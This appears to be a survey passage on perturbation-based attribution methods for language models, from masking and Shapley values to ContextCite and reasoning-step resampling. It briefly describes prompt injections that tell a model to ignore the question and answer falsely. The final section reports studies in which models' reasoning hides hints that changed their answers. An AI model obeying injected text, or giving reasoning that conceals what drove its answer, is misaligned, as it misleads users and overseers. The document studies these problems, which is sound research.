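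Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also has an added component that represents human-readable concepts, so this comparison does not isolate how much the masking lowers its scores. Its training makes the result of masking a token more meaningful, but masking one token at a time is still a leave-one-out method and can still miss the effects of words that act together.

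### Replacing words with other words

The other remedies keep the model unchanged and change what replaces the masked word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890. A comma does not express sentiment, so most of the drop presumably comes from the padding token itself.

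Instead of one fixed replacement, Kim and colleagues average the classifier's output over every token that could stand in the gap:

p(y | x without token i) = Σ p(y | x with t in place of token i) · p(t | the rest of x)

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the last factor is the probability BERT assigns to token t in that position. Replacing the comma with "a" barely changes the output, while replacing it with "not" cuts the output to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so that replacement has little effect on the average.

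The vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and the full sum requires running the classifier once for each. Skipping tokens with a probability below 0.00001 leaves an average of 791 per gap and gives nearly identical scores, but explaining a 20-token sentence would still take about 16,000 runs. Raising the cutoff to 0.001 reduces the average to 33 tokens per gap, and the scores have a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full calculation.

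The method gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced each word. The scores also depend on the model that proposes the replacements. In one review, the word "movie" scored 0.631 with standard BERT and 0.321 after the researchers trained BERT further on film reviews, although the classifier they were explaining had not changed.

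Hase and colleagues compared this kind of averaging with four other ways of removing tokens by measuring how much accuracy BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, lost with each. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best alternative, while a plain mask token was one of the two best. They take lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further out of distribution. But a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. For example, if "great" becomes "dull", a classifier that switches to negative is working correctly.

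A large language model can fill several gaps at once and keep the sentence fluent. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write new words for the gaps while leaving the unmasked words unchanged. It instructs Claude to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 altered copies and to push the classifier towards a different label in the other half. The method then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, as in ordinary LIME. An earlier method had a language model paraphrase the whole text, but a paraphrase can change wording, grammar and tone together, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

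The method requires one call to Claude, which produces all 20 copies, and 20 runs of the classifier. But if a sentence has more than 20 words, the surrogate has more weights to estimate than there are copies, so the result depends partly on the penalty that keeps those weights small.

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, and compared its scores with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. On film reviews, LIME-LLM reached an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.510 for ordinary LIME and 0.665 for Integrated Gradients, which needs white-box access. On ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM reached 0.598 and ordinary LIME only 0.255. Ordinary LIME deletes words, which seldom repairs an ungrammatical sentence, so the classifier's output gives little information about where the error is.

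These figures measure agreement with people, which is plausibility, although the paper calls it fidelity. Claude can also influence the result, because the method gives it the target label and deliberately masks words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Some of the agreement with human annotators may come from these choices rather than from the classifier.

### Adding noise instead of removing words

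*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps the words and adds random noise to a token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these limits, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Because every token gets the same amount of noise, a larger fall means the model is more sensitive to that token.

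Adding noise to embeddings requires access to them, which rules out most closed models. The researchers used 10 noise vectors and a 10-step search for each token. If every vector needs its own search, a 20-token prompt takes about 2,000 runs. The limit on the noise keeps the prediction the same, but that does not prove that the model is processing the altered embedding normally, since the embedding no longer corresponds to any word.

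The tests covered six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", Noiser had an average faithfulness score of 1.81, where zero means no better than random. Leave-one-out scored 0.46 and LIME 0.44. The faithfulness test may favour Noiser, because it blanks out parts of the token embeddings in proportion to each token's score, which is closer to what Noiser does than to deleting words.

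In another test, a 70-billion-parameter model received only the top-ranked half of each prompt's words and had to predict the completion. It succeeded for 51% of the prompts with leave-one-out's rankings, 45% with Noiser's and 39% with LIME's. This measures whether another model can predict the completion from the selected words, which is again closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The older methods did not consistently get worse as the models got larger. On the factual prompts, leave-one-out's faithfulness score rose from 0.16 on the smallest model to 0.78 on Llama3-8B, and LIME's rose from 0.24 to 0.66. When the task was to continue biographies, both methods scored lower on Llama3-8B than on the smallest model. These models come from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it offers little support for the idea that size alone makes perturbation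 fail.

### When two sentences share an answer

Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1932. In one version, the prompt includes "The bridge opened in 1932" and "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932", and either sentence is enough. In another, it includes "The stadium opened in 1934" and "The bridge is two years older than the stadium", and the answer requires both. Say the model assigns "1932" a probability of 0.95 when the prompt contains enough information to answer, and 0.05 otherwise.

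| | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With only one of them | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| With both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When either sentence is enough, the first one added contributes 0.90 and the second contributes nothing. When both are needed, the whole 0.90 comes from the second. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.45 in both cases. These values alone therefore can't show whether the model is combining two facts or has the same fact twice.

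Leave-one-out does separate the two cases, but a user who deleted every sentence with a zero score would delete the answer.

Natural wording solves none of this, because the scores in the example would be the same even if every version of the prompt were fluent. The missing information is the interaction between the sentences, which is the effect of having both minus the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is 0.90 − (0.90 + 0.90) = −0.90 when either sentence is enough and 0.90 − (0 + 0) = +0.90 when both are needed. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts work together.

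An analyst can calculate the interaction between two sentences from four runs. But a prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and more than 8 trillion groups of five. Earlier methods for measuring interactions check every group up to a chosen size, so they become impractical beyond about 20 parts.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking every group of words by assuming that only a few interactions have a large effect. In one example, a model classifies the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which wrongly suggests that "fails" is positive on its own. SPEX instead assigns the effect to the pair "never fails".

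SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible set of words, sentences or other parts:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ · F(k)

Here m records which parts are present, the sum runs over all sets k, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts how many members of k are present. A term changes sign whenever one of its parts is added or removed. F(k), called a Fourier coefficient, measures how much the set k matters.

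In the bridge example, the coefficient for each single sentence is −0.225 in both versions of the prompt. (It is negative because, under the sign convention, adding the sentence flips the term to +0.225.) The coefficient for the pair is −0.225 when either sentence is enough and +0.225 when both are needed. The Shapley value does not reflect this difference, because its formula in terms of these coefficients includes only sets with an odd number of parts.

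With 1,000 parts there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts, usually fewer than five. It finds the large ones in three steps.

- It masks parts in coordinated groups chosen so that the results give sums of many coefficients at once. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
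- It repeats the runs with selected parts switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send data over a noisy line, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
- It uses the coefficients it has identified to untangle sums that contain more than one, and repeats until it finds no more.

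SPEX needs roughly C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n model runs for an input of n parts. Kang and colleagues use three separate groupings (C = 3), 256 sums in each (b = 8) and a code that can correct five errors (t = 5). For 1,000 parts, that is 3 × 256 × 5 × 10, or about 38,000 runs. At one second each, they would take more than ten hours in sequence, but SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so they can run in parallel. Doubling the length of the input adds only 3,840 runs. The number of runs stays this low only while there are few enough important interactions for 256 sums to separate them.

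To test the result, Kang and colleagues used the coefficients to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured faithfulness by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to 20% higher than methods that score each part of the input separately. The tests used a small fine-tuned classifier for film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama for questions about longer texts.

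In one of those texts, which had 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This is encouraging, but annotators mark what a reader needs, and a model might answer correctly without using the same sentences.

SPEX can also help investigate mistakes in closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined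 both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. The researchers suggest that the model may have been over-fitted to that version. Rewriting the story without a trolley or a lever would test this directly.

### Fewer runs with a decision-tree proxy

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most uses of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another pattern. When a group of parts has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In the bridge example, the pair and both single sentences have coefficients of the same size. On a set of film reviews and a set of captioned images, the researchers took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one part from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

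ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that has already split on "never" can split next on "fails", so it builds up an interaction one part at a time. The algorithm then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on the film reviews and images.

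ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model that scores each part separately. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the linear model had stopped, as one would expect if the linear model could not represent the remaining interactions.

A tenth of the SPEX budget for 1,000 parts would be about 4,000 runs, but the longest text inputs Butler and colleagues tested had 512 words. They used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n runs, where n is the number of parts. For 1,000 parts, that would be about 20,000 to 80,000 runs. Either figure is feasible for investigating one important output on a small model, but not for explaining every reply of a chatbot.

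The shortcut fails if the pattern is absent. The trees performed poorly in a simulation where groups of five parts mattered but the smaller groups inside them did not. The output of either method is also harder to read than a list of word scores, because a person may have to interpret dozens of overlapping groups.

Both methods still depend on masking, and their faithfulness scores measure how well the methods predict the model's response to masked text. Their random masks remove about half of the input on average. For the question-answering tests, Butler and colleagues replaced the missing parts with a token for unknown words. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, the same replacement put at least 97% of the altered film reviews out of distribution. A surrogate can predict a model's response to such text very accurately and still reveal little about how the model handles the original prompt.

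## Explaining generated text by changing the prompt

When a word is removed from a film review, an analyst can score the word by how much the classifier's probability rises or falls. A chatbot returns text, so the analyst first has to turn the difference between two replies into a number. Suppose a model has read the two sentences about the bridge and replies "It opened in 1932." With one sentence deleted, it might reply "The bridge opened in 1932", which gives the same answer in different words, or "It opened in 1934", which gives a different answer in nearly the same words. The reply may also change from one run to the next even when the prompt stays the same, and each run of a large model takes time and costs money.

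### Turning a reply into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that turns text into a number a scalarizer. Their method, MExGen, works with several of them. If the analyst can see the model's probabilities, there is no need to generate a second reply. The software gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original reply, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that reply. The score is the average log probability,

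score = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the reply. Say the reply has five tokens, and deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.1 without affecting the other four. The score falls by log(9)/5, or 0.44. If the reply had 50 tokens, the same change would lower it by only 0.04. An instruction about tone that slightly affects all 50 tokens could then outscore the sentence that supplied the date.

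When a service returns only text, MExGen generates a new reply to each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original reply. It can turn both replies into vectors and compare their directions, match the replies token by token using BERT's vectors (BERTScore), or use a separate model to calculate how likely the original reply is, given the new one. All of these methods rely on a second model with its own weaknesses. A similarity model might, for instance, treat "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1934" as almost the same.

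The choice of scalarizer affects the explanation. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained a small summarizer with different scalarizers, the log-probability rankings clearly differed from the text-only ones. Even the rankings from two text-only scalarizers had a correlation of only 0.75. The log-probability explanations performed best when checked against other scalarizers, so the researchers recommend using log probability where it is available. Among the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to log probability.

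In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the BERTScore explanations captured how the model wrote its summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations may sometimes be no worse with access only to the model's text. But participants saw only the text and the highlighting, so their answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

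A narrower option is to compare two tokens. To find out why the model wrote "1934" instead of "1932", an analyst can measure how changes to the prompt affect the difference between the two tokens' logits at that position. The effect of anything that makes both years more likely, such as a question beginning with "when", largely cancels out. This works only if the mistake lies in a single token and there is an obvious alternative.

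Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the original reply and average its probability over possible replacements for a prompt token, much as Kim and colleagues did for classifiers. Each token's score compares the reply's probability under the full prompt with this average. A negative score means the model would have been more likely to give this reply with another token in its place. In one test, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question that followed the label "Passage". Part of that label had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to a token that would turn the label into something like "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. The study covers only seven prompts and models with fewer than two billion parameters, but it shows how an analyst can use a score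 to choose an edit to test.

### From sentences to words

These methods need more computation when the prompt is long. LIME normally uses thousands of altered copies, whatever the length of the input. MExGen's version, C-LIME, uses a fixed number per unit, for example ten, and removes only a few units at a time so that each copy stays close to the original. MExGen also scores whole sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

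Suppose a 1,000-word document has 40 sentences of 25 words each. At ten runs per unit, scoring every word separately takes 10,000 runs, while scoring every sentence takes 400. If the analyst then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into words and leaves the other 37 whole, the resulting 112 units take another 1,120 runs, for a total of 1,520. This takes far fewer runs than scoring every word, but a word that matters inside a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

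Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP method for text, on all five combinations of model and dataset, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. For the small summarizer on one news dataset, the area under the curve of output change was 14.7 for C-LIME and 10.7 for PartitionSHAP. For a 20-billion-parameter model available to the researchers only through an API, the areas were 21.3 and 20.0. The scalarizers differed between the two models, so the gaps are not directly comparable. In a later version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) also report that their explanations were more faithful than those language models gave of their own output.

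### When the same prompt gives different replies

Because a model samples its tokens, an analyst who deletes a word from the prompt and gets a different reply can't tell from one comparison whether the deletion caused the change.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare many replies with many others. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, sample replies to both prompts, and calculate

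2A − B − C

where A is the average distance in meaning between a reply to the first prompt and a reply to the second, and B and C are the average distances among replies to the same prompt. Suppose replies to the same prompt typically differ by 0.20. If replies to different prompts also differ by 0.20, the result is zero and the token has no detectable effect. If they differ by 0.35, the result is 0.30. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

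In an example about legal advice, this method showed that the replies depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method needs a lot of sampling. With 20 replies per prompt and three neighbours per token, a 50-token prompt takes about 3,000 runs.

Shapley values have a further problem with random replies. For two parts of a prompt, a and b, the formula gives

φₐ = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

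φ_b = ½[v(b) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(a)]

When we add the two shares, v(a) and v(b) cancel, leaving v(a, b) − v(∅), as they should. But if the software reruns the model for each term, it might get 0.6 for v(a) in the first line and 0.8 in the second, so the two no longer cancel and the sum is off by 0.1.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which Shapley guarantees still hold. Their results follow, with the number of runs for a prompt of ten parts.

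| Method | Shares add up to the total | Equal contributions get equal scores | No contribution gets zero | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a new run each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, with each result stored and reused | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of three parts | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

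A "yes" in the top row means only that a part gets a score of zero if adding it never changed any of the outputs the analyst observed. When replies are random, adding a part that has no real effect will still usually change some of those outputs, so the part gets a nonzero score.

Storing the results makes the shares add up and cuts the number of runs by a factor of ten, but it also hides the randomness. A second analysis with new replies could give different scores, and the user couldn't tell this from the first. Naudot and colleagues point out that this can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several replies for each set of parts reduces the noise. If the software also stores and reuses those averages, the shares add up again, but the analysis takes several times as many runs.

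Scoring the probability of the original reply avoids the problem because it requires no new sampling. The explanation then applies only to that reply, which may be one of many the model could have given.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that perturbation can explain generated text. When a model answers a question using documents in its prompt, the method identifies the sentences in those documents that led to a particular statement in the reply.

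ContextCite looks for the sentences that led the model to write a statement, whether or not they support it. Suppose the model misreads "The stadium opened in 1934" and writes that the bridge opened in 1934. Nothing in the documents supports that claim, so a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. ContextCite should find the sentence about the stadium, because deleting it makes the mistake less likely. If the model took the date from its training data, deleting sentences should make little difference, so they should all score close to zero.

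ContextCite works in four steps:

- It splits the documents into sentences and makes altered copies of the prompt. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted from each copy, and the question always stays.
- For each copy, it records the probability p that the model would produce the original statement, given the reply up to that point.
- It converts each probability to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is easier to fit with a straight line.
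- It fits a linear surrogate that predicts the logit from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

The fit uses a technique called LASSO, which chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here gᵢ is the logit for copy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if that copy contains sentence j and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer sentences with a nonzero weight.

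In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 altered copies of the text, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly. LASSO can succeed if nearly all of the true weights are close to zero, and here two sentences accounted for most of the effect. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on whether the copy contained both sentences, only the first, only the second or neither. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

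Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two metrics. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less likely the statement becomes without the k highest-scoring sentences. The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. To compute it, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and measured how closely the ranking of these sums matched the ranking of the statement's actual probabilities. A method could do well on the first metric by finding one crucial sentence and still do poorly on the second.

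The tests used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The tasks were answering questions from a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require information from several documents, and summarizing news. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning and the model's average attention to each sentence. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Increasing the number of copies, up to 256, improved ContextCite's scores further.

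Both metrics delete sentences, as the method does, so they can't show that deletion is the right way to measure influence. A test with prompt injections gives more independent evidence. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document, such as a command to ignore the question and give a false answer. When such an attack succeeds, researchers already know what caused the reply. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, both for attacks written by hand and for those found by an optimization algorithm.

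Llama was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text. It also answered questions more accurately on a second attempt that used only those sentences.

### Why so few runs are enough

ContextCite uses the same basic idea as LIME, but on an easier problem, because its units are whole sentences. Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, so the altered prompts should be less out of distribution than prompts with masked words. A deletion can still leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. There are also fewer units, since a 2,000-word article may have only about 100 sentences.

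Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In question answering and summarization, often only a small number of sentences were relevant, even when the text was long.

ContextCite's task is also narrow. It estimates which sentences in the prompt made one statement in the reply more likely. It does not explain the whole reply or how the model understood the text. The task remains possible with a larger model, although each run takes more compute.

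The linear surrogate still misses interactions, which SPEX was designed to find. When the surrogate is fitted to all four combinations of the two bridge sentences, it gives each sentence the same weight whether either one alone is enough or both are needed, as Shapley values do.

### Cheaper explanations

Thirty-two runs for every statement is still a lot for a service that answers millions of questions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace most of these runs with a calculation from the model's attention weights. The attention part of each layer contains several heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens it draws information from. Some heads are much better guides to a token's influence than others, which explains why a plain average over heads can fail. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

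score of source i = Σₕ θₕ · (average attention from the statement to source i in head h)

To learn the coefficients θ, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 random deletions in each, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, explaining a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 explanations, the total computation, including training, is less than ContextCite would need at 32 runs per statement.

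AT2 performed about as well as using many deletions to fit a new surrogate to each example. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task being explained. However, the method needs white-box access, and it defines influence by the effects of the deletions it learned to predict.

When a closed model is expensive to query, a cheaper model can be used to explain it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 examples from GPT-4o with LIME, at 1,000 runs each, would cost more than $100. They run LIME or KernelSHAP on a small model instead, after two checks. Once per task, they test on up to 50 examples whether the small model's explanations predict the large model's behavior at least 90% as well as explanations made from the large model. Then, for each new input, they check that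 both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they query the large model instead.

For GPT-4o, this cut the average cost by 90.5%. On multiple-choice questions, LIME explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts 80.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for explanations made from GPT-4o. The researchers also added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts, then removed the examples that the small model's explanations scored negatively. This brought accuracy on a test of physical common sense to 90.7%, compared with 91.5% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 79.6% when examples were deleted at random.

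These results show that the two models often react similarly to the same changes, but not that they reach their answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues expect the models to react less similarly on problems that need complex reasoning. The method would then have to query the large model more often, which would reduce the savings.

*RoPE-LIME* (2026) also uses a smaller open model, but keeps the closed model's reply. It queries the closed model once, then uses the open model to calculate how likely that reply is under different versions of the prompt. This removes the sampling noise and most of the cost. But because the probabilities come from the open model, the scores describe how the prompt affects the reply's likelihood under that model rather than under the closed model that generated it.

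### When the model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write intermediate text, often at length, before their final answer, so a sentence in the prompt can influence the answer indirectly through this text. Suppose the model writes "The stadium opened in 1934 and the bridge is two years older, so the bridge opened in 1932", and then answers "1932". If an analyst deletes the stadium sentence from the prompt but keeps this reasoning, the answer will hardly change, because the reasoning already contains the answer. The stadium sentence gets a score near zero even though the reasoning depended on it.

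Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence through the intermediate text. Their method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score how much each piece of generated text depends on everything before it, including earlier generated text. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each piece sum to 1. The result is a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text. (It is a graph of text, unlike the graphs of internal features that other researchers build from activations.)

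Suppose the reasoning sentence depends equally on the two prompt sentences, and the answer depends 80% on the reasoning, 5% on the stadium sentence and 15% on the other prompt sentence.

| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on the answer | Influence through the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The stadium opened in 1934" | 0.05 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "The bridge is two years older than the stadium" | 0.15 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.55 |

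When there are more steps, CAGE multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer, then adds up the products. If the matrix A holds all the direct scores, the totals are A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹.

In tests on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average gain in faithfulness over methods that count only direct influence reached 40%. The method sets negative scores to zero, which loses some information. If the model writes "it can't be 1934, because that is the stadium", the part of the prompt that counted against 1934 may disappear from the graph. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads through the text, not a description of the model's internal computation.

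An analyst may also want to know which steps of the reasoning mattered. AT2 can score these steps the same way it scores sentences in a document, and in tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model it again performed about as well as making many deletions. Deletion has a weakness here because reasoning is often repetitive, so a later sentence may restate the deleted one.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Thought Anchors* by resampling. They cut the reasoning off just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They then compare the final answers from runs in which the new sentence meant something different with those from runs that kept the original sentence. Since the model writes the replacement itself, the text stays natural, and later steps can adapt to the change.

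One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was heading towards an answer of 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and check. Resampling showed that this sentence made the correct answer much more likely. Across their problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have more influence than sentences in which it calculated.

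This method requires a lot of computation. For a chain of 150 sentences, 100 continuations per sentence means 15,000 continuations, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. The result is also specific to that chain of reasoning. A sentence may show little influence because the model would nearly always reach the same answer another way, even if the answer it gave depended on that sentence.

### Explaining realistic mistakes

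Many of these tests use questions whose answers are in a short text. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain mistakes on standard benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, programming and using software tools. The tool-use prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, and explained the difference between the two tokens' logits.

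They worked backward through the layers, dividing the logit difference among the activations and finally among the input tokens, rather than perturbing the prompt. This method requires white-box access, but like perturbation, it gives each part of the prompt a score. The study therefore helps show how much such scores can explain.

The researchers first had to find mistakes that fit this format. Swapping in the better token had to make the model continue correctly, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the better token's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

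| Benchmark | Mistakes collected | Share with a suitable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Using tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Altogether, about 196 of the 926 mistakes qualified. In the remaining four-fifths, the researchers could not find a single token that met these conditions.

Among the mistakes that did qualify, the input scores usually showed a recognisable pattern, except in mathematics. One prompt was for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score showed no such effect. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the score clearly showed this effect. Giving too little weight to a relevant token, as Qwen3-0.6B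 did here, was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

Many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4". The next digit is 1, but the model wrote 0. The scores can show the obvious fact that the answer depended on 1.0175 and 20, but not where the calculation went wrong, because the calculation is not in the prompt.

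Tan and colleagues checked part of their method by masking the highest-scoring tokens. On average, masking about two was enough to stop the model from making its mistake. The patterns are less certain, because people had to look at the scores and decide which tokens should have mattered. The models also had no more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models make the simplest mistakes, such as the comma, less often.

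### Testing one change at a time

An analyst who suspects a particular cause can write two prompts that differ only in that cause and compare the answers, without scoring every part of the prompt. Direct queries of this kind also did better than attribution scores on the small tabular models, where the analyst knew which question to ask.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to test whether models' written reasoning is faithful. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason step by step. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, they added a remark from the user suggesting an answer. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasoning that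 supported the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on two models that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured one option, or a file that appeared to contain the answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and R1's in 39%. Both models acknowledged the hints more often than the older models had acknowledged their cues, although the experiments differ too much for a precise comparison.

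Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. Suppose a model chooses option C in 20% of its runs without a hint and in 80% with a hint towards C. Up to a quarter of the C answers in the hinted runs might have been C without the hint, and in those runs, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint could be faithful. Chen and colleagues corrected their figures for chance switches, but nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint changed the answer.

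Comparing a model's answers to a prompt with and without a hint, over enough runs, can show that the hint changes how often the model gives an answer. This comparison does not require a surrogate model or a choice of baseline, both prompts can be ordinary text, and it works on closed models. If the answers change and the model's reasoning does not mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the result.

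The opposite outcomes are harder to interpret. A model may mention a hint but reach its answer without using it. If the answer does not change, the model may have ignored the hint, or it may have used a hint that agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. A test with one kind of hint gives little evidence about influences it leaves out.

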